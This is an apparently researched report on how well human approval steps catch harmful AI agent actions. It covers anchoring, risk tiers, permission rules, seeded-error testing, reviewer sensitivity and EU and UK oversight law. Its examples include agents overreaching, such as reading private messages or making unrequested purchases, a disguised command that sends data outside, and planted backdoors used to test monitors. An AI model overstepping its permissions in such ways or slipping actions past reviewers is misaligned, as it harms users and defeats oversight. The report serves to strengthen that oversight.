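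In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested only the effect of deciding before seeing the AI's answers. They studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%. The gap almost disappeared for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists checked those more carefully anyway.

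Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. On the findings with the most dependable answers, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). If both kinds of mistake matter equally, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance, so the one-third threshold is only a rough guide.

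The radiologists who decided first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. They may have been confident for good reason, but people can also anchor on their first answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports an experiment in which some people saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong, but also kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI was right. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, also notes the risk that people will commit to their first response.

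The largest reported benefit comes from a test that provides little evidence about catching errors. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People scored 33% without help, 49% with ChatGPT available from the start, and 67% when they could try each puzzle before getting access to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and people who had tried first consulted it about twice as often. Trying first made people more willing to ask for good advice, but the test could not show whether it would help them reject bad advice, as a reviewer also has to do.

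Deciding first therefore suits a reviewer who knows something the agent doesn't, as the engineer might know the backup schedule. How much time it adds is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase, but their radiologists had to examine every image anyway. An engineer who now glances at a command for two seconds would have to start doing part of the agent's work, which isn't practical 200 times a day. A lighter version would ask the engineer only what must still be true after the command runs, such as "we can restore yesterday's data". Neither experiment tested such a question, but it takes seconds to answer and would give the engineer something to check the command against.

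### Listing reasons against the proposal

Reviewers have often already seen the proposal. In that case, they can be required to "consider the opposite" by listing reasons why the suggested value or option may be wrong. This technique addresses the selective search behind anchoring, because listing objections requires people to look for facts they would otherwise overlook.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by an anchor when they listed arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of the counterarguments added together, which suggests that counterarguments counteract the anchor's effect without removing it.

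*The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* later found that considering the opposite had a small and uneven benefit when people rated suppliers. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68.2%, compared with 73.5% for those who didn't. This difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and ratings of the supplier's service didn't clearly change.

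Even a reliable shift of that size might not change whether a reviewer approves an action. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, the technique could work by leading people to split the difference between two possibilities, or by making them less certain so that they move towards the middle. Both make sense for a rating or an estimate, but an approval step has no middle option. An engineer whose confidence in the deletion falls from 90% to 75% may still click "Approve". The technique would help more if one of the listed reasons led the engineer to check something.

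Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested related prompts on people reviewing AI plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. After making a first judgement, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

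People who named assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed reliably from the people who had no prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower among people who named assumptions than among those who just clicked "Proceed". These conflicting results make it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that naming assumptions works best. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so their preferences don't show which prompt works best either.

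The prompts added no measurable mental load, but they were easy to satisfy. People could choose an assumption from a list written by a language model, and no answer counted as wrong. In the backup example, the assumption worth checking is that nothing newer depends on the old files. An engineer who thought of it would probably look into it, but ticking "the files are old" would also satisfy the prompt. Reviewers who had to give an objection all day could start doing so without thinking.

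### Placing checks to save time

Reviewers can think harder about each request only if there are few of them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model of how often an agent should stop for confirmation during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the result looked wrong, people typically went back to the start, checked each step until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

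Checking only at the end makes an early error expensive. If an agent goes wrong at step 2 of 10, it has to redo nine steps. With another check after step 5, it has to redo only four. But every check takes time, and most of them find nothing. The model looks for the cheapest balance. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish is

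*T(i, j) = c + P × B(j) + Σₘ Pₘ × [ Dₘ + Rₘ + B(m − 1) ]*

Here *c* is the time for the check, *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is correct, and *B(j)* is the shortest expected time to finish from *j*. The sum covers each place where the first error could be. *Pₘ* is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, *Dₘ* is the time to find it, and *Rₘ* is the time to correct it and redo the steps up to *j*. A program starts from the final step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best positions for the other checks.

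Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks placed by the model, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but only 2% when it came in the middle, and they made late errors slightly slower to deal with. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

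These results concern efficiency, and the model could be a poor guide to safety. It counts only time, so a wrong item in a shopping cart and a lost backup differ only in how long they take to redo. Its checks also come after the steps they cover, which is too late for an irreversible deletion. It assumes that a user who checks will notice any error, although people in the eight-person study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues recognise the first limitation and suggest that future versions account for factors other than time and include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

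The model also assigns fewer checks to more reliable agents. This is sensible when errors do little harm, but when an error is rare and disastrous, the time saved is almost no help to an employer deciding whether to keep a check.

### Sorting actions by risk and reversibility

Many organisations instead require approval based on how much harm an action could do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes three tiers in its guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions by itself, carries out medium-risk actions and notifies an operator, and waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible actions. An automated filter first removes actions that break a fixed policy, so people mainly see the doubtful cases. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to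 a safe default, which for a deletion would be to keep the files.

Tiers address habituation by making requests rarer. If 190 of the engineer's 200 daily requests no longer need approval, the engineer could spend five minutes on each of the other ten in the fifty minutes it would have taken to read all 200 carefully. People might not use the time that way, and AWS reports no measurements. The drawback is that nobody reviews a harmful action if the system puts it in the wrong tier.

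Sorting is harder than the guidance makes it look. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that uses a language model to label agents' tools by what they can do, such as spend, send or delete. On a test set of 120 tools, chosen to include difficult ones, a simulated ban on each type of action failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and unnecessarily stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

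Yan's program labels a tool from its name, description and input format, not from what the agent asks it to do each time. This is a problem for commands like the engineer's `find`, which only lists files unless someone adds `-delete`. A system that sorted commands by name would have to either interrupt every harmless search or let the deletion through. The size of the loss can also depend on facts outside the command. For example, deleting a ninety-day-old archive loses little if a newer full copy exists.

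A company can sometimes make an action reversible instead of reviewing it more carefully. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. These help only if someone discovers the problem in time. The engineer could have moved the old backups to a holding folder for a month, but this would have freed no space if the folder was on the same disk. The month might also have passed before anyone tried to restore anything.

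### Rules that users write in advance

A user could also make some decisions before the agent starts, when no unfinished task is waiting on them. Yan tested this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks ("overreach"), such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

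One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model picked for review. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask about | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
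| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants in the rule-writing group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already working.

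Choosing "ask" protects people only if they refuse overreaching requests when asked. Participants often didn't, even when they had said beforehand that they would want to. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the simulation, chosen "ask" as the rule, and then received a request for that kind of overreach. The participant approved the request in 24 of those cases.

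Yan's experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules approved requests more often. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, or treated a request that got past the rules as legitimate. Selection explains part of the gap in approval rates, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't receive those requests. But it can't explain the whole result, because more unwanted actions went ahead in total, even counting the automatic refusals.

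The assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group. Among the participants recruited before that, the difference was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. What counted as a failure is also debatable. All 31 people with an "ask" rule who were offered a call to the airport to confirm the flight accepted it, and many travellers would be glad of one. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, either. Approving the request to read private messages is harder to excuse, and 17 of the 23 people who received that request did so.

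Firm "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions but also 11 necessary ones, because a single category could contain both. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might make people more willing to commit to a firm rule. For private information, though, "never" would have blocked nothing useful in this simulation, and only 10 of 35 people chose it. People couldn't know that in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable way to leave the decision until later.

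The rule "ask before deleting anything" would not have helped the engineer, because the agent did ask. The rule "never delete the most recent full backup" would have saved the July copy, if the software could identify which file that was. Someone who understood the backups would have had to write that rule, but only once, and it would have worked even on a busy Friday.

### Why a second reviewer may miss the same fault

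Requiring a second approval can guard against one person's inattention or ignorance, but it helps less when both reviewers look at the same screen, because they tend to miss the same things. If each reviewer misses 30% of bad proposals and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they tend to miss the same proposals, the figure will be higher.

Suppose that 80 of 100 bad proposals have a fault that shows on the screen, and the other 20 have one that depends on something the screen leaves out. Each reviewer misses 15% of the visible faults and 90% of the hidden ones, which makes 12 + 18 = 30. The second reviewer then catches most of the 12 visible faults that the first one missed, leaving about two. Of the 18 hidden faults, about 16 get past the second reviewer as well. Together they miss 18 bad proposals, twice as many as the simple multiplication predicts. In general,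 for two reviewers who each miss a share *m*,

*share both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)*

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. In this example it is about 0.43. At 0 the second reviewer helps as much as the multiplication suggests, and at 1 the second reviewer adds nothing.

Giving the second reviewer different information also helps. If that reviewer had records such as the backup schedule, and so missed only 30% of the hidden faults, the pair would miss about 7 of the 100 instead of 18.

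Seeing the same suggestion can also push reviewers towards the same answer. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with one another slightly more than those who first decided on their own (0.55 against 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Some of that extra agreement was on correct answers, but readers who agree more often have fewer chances to catch each other's mistakes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, notes that later human review can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

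*Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, describes a flight simulation study in which two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people flying alone. Crew members work side by side, see the same displays and hear each other's opinions, and each may assume the other has checked.

The second reviewer may also defer to the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested four radiologists who reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. So a colleague might be less critical of the agent's command after seeing that an engineer has approved it. Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided would avoid this without taking more time.

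A second human reviewer roughly doubles the labour, so the practice is limited to a few high-risk actions. An AI critic is cheaper and doesn't get tired, but it can miss the same problems as the agent, especially if it is the same model given the same trace. In Yan's experiment, the screening model received the user's task and a neutral description of each action, but not the assistant's own account of it. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

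That is a good result for a critic, though the test covered only 18 scripted actions. But the critic could only refer actions to participants, not block them, and participants still approved 46% of the overreach it referred. The automated check in Claude Code can block actions itself, and it stopped most of the dangerous commands that testers had approved. If Yan's model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed. An employer who adds a critic therefore has to decide whether it should only advise the reviewer or block actions unless someone else overrules it.

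## Testing whether a review is real

A company that adds a critic, a second reviewer or a better approval screen needs to find out whether the change stops more bad actions. Most companies already have the approval rate, but they can't use it to measure this.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that reviewers catch 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and refuse 3% of all prompts, like ordinary users of Claude Code. In 10,000 prompts, the averages would be:

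| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.4 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Harmless | 298.6 | 9,691.4 | 9,990 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

These reviewers let through almost nine of the ten dangerous prompts, and only about one in 220 of their refusals stops anything dangerous. The company can't tell this from the 97% approval rate, which would be the same if the reviewers had caught all ten or none. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would refuse only the ten dangerous prompts and approve 99.9%.

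Agreement rates in other fields are just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system without thinking, or the system may usually have been right.

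The company could have an expert reread some of the approved prompts. About nine of the 9,700 are dangerous, so the expert would have to reread roughly 2,700 for a 95% chance of encountering at least one, and would then have to recognise it. Planting bad proposals to see whether reviewers approve them takes much less work.

### Catches, false refusals and sensitivity

A seeded error is a proposal the company knows is bad, placed among ordinary ones. The company can count how many seeded errors a reviewer refuses. It also has to count refusals of good proposals, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every seeded error.

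Some reviewers catch every threat but also block many safe commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a reviewer's ability to tell good from bad proposals from their general readiness to refuse. Let *H* be the share of bad proposals that the reviewer refuses and *F* the share of good ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, and the leaning towards approval, *c*, are

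*d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)*

*c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]*

As in Benk and Miller's threshold, *Z* converts a share into standard deviations from 50%. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer refuses good and bad proposals equally often. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards approval, so the share of bad proposals they approve is larger than the share of good proposals they refuse.

Hossain and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate both for their four approval screens. With the conventional prompt, reviewers refused 54 of 120 harmful requests (45%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). The *Z* values are −0.13 and −1.38, so *d′* is about 1.26.

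| Interface | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Leaning towards approval (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with the ledger caught more harmful requests, partly because they were better at telling them from harmless ones but more because they were more willing to refuse. If reviewers with the conventional prompt had been as willing to refuse as the ledger group, but no better at telling requests apart, they would have caught about 67% of the harmful requests and refused 21% of the harmless ones. If they had instead matched only the ledger group's ability to tell requests apart, they would have caught about 55% of the harmful ones.

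The gain in sensitivity is also less certain. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the difference in *d′* between the conventional prompt and the ledger is 0.52, with a margin of error of about 0.54. The change in leaning is 0.57, with a margin of about 0.27. The experiment is therefore fairly clear evidence that the ledger made people more willing to refuse, but weaker evidence that it made them better judges.

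In ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare, reviewers would probably go back to approving most requests. If they refused only 3% of harmless requests but kept the sensitivity they had in the experiment, they would catch about 27% of harmful requests with the conventional prompt and 46% with the ledger. This comparison is fairer than the raw catch rates, but sensitivity may not carry over from the experiment, in which half the requests were harmful.

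*d′* can't be calculated for the experiment with 1,053 testers, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless prompts. If they refused 1% of harmless prompts, their *d′* was about 1.2, close to the result for the conventional prompt above. If they refused 3%, it was about 0.8, and if they refused 13.6%, it was zero. The 3% refusal rate that Anthropic does report comes from users doing their own work, who may be more or less willing to refuse than paid testers.

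### Where to plant errors, and which ones

Regulators in other fields already use seeded errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

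They propose two similar tests for companies whose agents do AI research. In one, the company plants flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, anywhere in the agents' work and counts how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. In the other, it gives flawed proposals to the people who decide whether to go ahead with a large training run or deploy a model, and counts how many proposals they override.

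A company would need both tests, because a reviewer can't catch a flaw that never reaches them. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Even perfect reviewers could miss most planted flaws if the automated filters sent them the wrong 50.

Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives it a professional interest in such tests, but it makes a fair point that no company has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic's 1,053 testers had the different task of approving an agent's commands during a coding session.

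The result depends heavily on which errors the company plants, and planting only obvious dangers would make reviewers look better than they are. Players of the browser game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete every file on the machine. They missed 64.7% when the command was `npm run analyze`, which looks routine but here ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The history just above the prompt showed the script.

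Small errors are harder to catch than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A company should therefore report catch rates by type and size of error, and include cases like the invoice file, where the danger lies in the agent's earlier steps.

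The company also has to decide what counts as a catch. *EduPanel* counted an error as caught if an expert expressed low agreement with the AI's rating. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). This may not be a failure, since an expert who spots a wrong AI rating has good reason to keep their own. At an approval step, though, doubt alone doesn't stop the action, so only a refusal or a correction should count as a catch.

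### How many errors to plant

The number of seeded errors depends on what the company wants to show. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of bad proposals, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For *m* = 5%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so a reviewer who catches 59 out of 59 very probably misses fewer than one in twenty. Similar calculations give these numbers, all at 95% confidence:

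| What the company wants to show | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| The catch rate to within 10 percentage points, if it is near 50% | 96 |
| The catch rate to within 5 percentage points, if it is near 50% | 385 |
| That a reviewer with a perfect score misses fewer than 5% | 59 |
| That a reviewer with a perfect score misses fewer than 1% | 299 |

If an engineer sees 200 requests a day, planting an error in one of every 100 would produce 59 cases in about six weeks. Planting one in every 1,000, which is closer to how rare real dangers are, would take more than a year to produce as many.

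A crude test needs far fewer planted errors. If the pass mark is five catches out of ten, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would pass less than 1% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail less than 1% of the time. Ten cases are therefore enough to identify a reviewer who hardly looks, but not to show that someone is good enough to guard the company's backups. Planting two errors for each of fifty reviewers would give a reasonable estimate of their average catch rate, but hardly any information about each person.

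### Whether planting errors changes the review

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in real life, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Results from the browser game are consistent with this. Players who knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of commands, missed a third of the threats. Anthropic's testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring and saw one dangerous command each, missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The people and commands also differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to expectation.

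A company can reduce this problem by planting errors rarely and without warning, though it may want reviewers to know that some requests are tests. An engineer who expects a planted error somewhere in the next hundred requests has a reason to read them, and learning the result afterwards gives the engineer feedback that approval steps normally lack. This benefit probably lasts only as long as the company keeps planting errors, so a good score during a one-month trial is weak evidence of how well reviewers will do over the following year.

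Seeding has its own risks. Reviewers may learn what the planted errors look like and search for those instead of real ones. They may also approve a strange command because they assume it is another test. The company therefore has to vary the planted errors and make sure, as in Anthropic's experiment, that approving one does no damage.

### Time, reasons, overrides and confidence

Companies may prefer signs that they can collect from ordinary work, the most promising of which is the time a reviewer spends. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect after finding it.

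More time doesn't always mean better review, either, since reviewers with the ledger were faster than those with the chronological log and caught slightly more. If a company set a minimum time, reviewers could wait it out without reading. Time is more useful for ruling out a review than for confirming one, because nobody can check a long script in two seconds, but someone who leaves it open for two minutes may not be reading it.

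Dissanayake and colleagues found that typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing weren't reliable signs either. Programmers who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that rewarded visible activity might therefore penalise its most careful reviewers.

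Programmers' stated confidence barely distinguished the defects they caught from those they missed, and the confidence of reviewers who used the ledger was barely more informative than their average accuracy. Hossain and colleagues measured the ledger reviewers' confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better, and got 0.143. These reviewers were right 80.8% of the time, so stating 80.8% confidence in every decision would have scored 0.155.

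Questions about the request itself may work better. Hossain and colleagues also tested whether reviewers understood what they were approving. Comprehension rose from 57% with the conventional prompt to 82% with the ledger, and the four interfaces ranked in the same order on comprehension as on catches. Four interfaces provide only weak evidence that comprehension predicts catches, but a question such as "Which files will this delete?" is easy to add and has a right answer.

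Written reasons can show whether a reviewer considered anything specific to the case, though people can learn to write a stock phrase. TechDispatch suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output. But if reviewers have to explain only refusals, approving becomes the easier choice. This adds to the personal disadvantage of overruling a recommendation, which McLaughlin and Spiess describe. It would be better to ask for reasons for both approvals and refusals, but only on the few requests that justify the effort.

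Overrides show that a reviewer is able and willing to disagree, but not that they disagree in the right cases. A low override count can also reflect managers' policy as much as reviewers' judgement. TechDispatch describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Client advisers could officially change its classifications, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this.

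### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

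These duties don't apply yet. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The deadline for the first group was originally 2 August 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that tidies an ordinary company's server probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

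Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the amendment kept the duty to appoint competent overseers. But neither article of the Act sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires an organisation to test them with known errors. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective until someone has shown that it works, while a company could reply that training its staff and giving them a stop button is enough.

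Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared standards relevant to AI agents in drug development, including the AI Act, and found a similar gap. The standards set no minimum requirements for testing an agent's behaviour in realistic scenarios. Their own framework includes validating human review by checking whether a reviewer can see and contest a failure at the point where they are supposed to intervene, with enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

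UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can avoid some duties by showing that a person was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has said in its guidance on AI that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a system's recommendations and must not apply them routinely. It has also told organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree and the organisation can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated.

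This comes closer to requiring proof, because the organisation must produce evidence about what its reviewers do. But acceptance rates have the same weakness as the 97% approval rate.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper defines human involvement as "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. Establishing either requires comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer, or testing the reviewer on cases with known answers. The paper recommends regular external audits that examine, among other things, how far operators depend on the system. But it expressly offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation can't breach it. None of these rules therefore clearly obliges an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors.

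### Should the evidence come first?

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks that oversight rules without such proof can do harm. In a 2022 paper, he surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies then make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, because agencies can answer critics by promising human review without fixing the algorithm. They also shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the worker who operates it.

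Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies people's work with automated systems, calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. In the backup example, the company's log would show that the engineer clicked "Approve", but not that the screen left out the July archive or that this was the fortieth request of the afternoon.

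Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. For an AI agent, the evidence could include a seeded test with the actual screen, workload and reviewers. If reviewers caught 14% of dangerous commands in that test, the company would have little basis for blaming an engineer who later missed one.

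Some evidence supports Green's doubts about reviewers. TechDispatch describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. But the call workers in Allegheny County often corrected faulty scores, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms doesn't hold in general. These mixed results are a reason to test each oversight arrangement, as Green's proposal would require.

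A more practical objection is that the proposal could keep a useful system out of service while an agency gathers evidence, even if the existing process is worse. Officials working without the system also make mistakes, often without anyone measuring them. The fair comparison is between the system with its reviewers and whatever the agency would otherwise do. A small trial on reversible decisions could provide evidence for that comparison without a long delay.

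Defenders of human review can also reply that catching errors isn't its only purpose. If a person makes the final decision, somebody has to answer for it, and someone who loses a benefit or a job can appeal to a human. An official who misses most of the algorithm's mistakes during review may still correct one when the person affected points it out.

This is a good argument for a right of appeal but a weaker one for approval steps. An applicant who appeals brings facts that the first reviewer didn't have, whereas a reviewer at an approval step often sees only what the agent supplies. An appeal also comes too late for an irreversible action, such as deleting the July backup. Naming a reviewer gives the public somebody to blame, but that person may not have been able to prevent the harm. If the engineer couldn't see what the command would destroy, the people who chose the agent, its permissions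 and the approval screen should answer for the harm.
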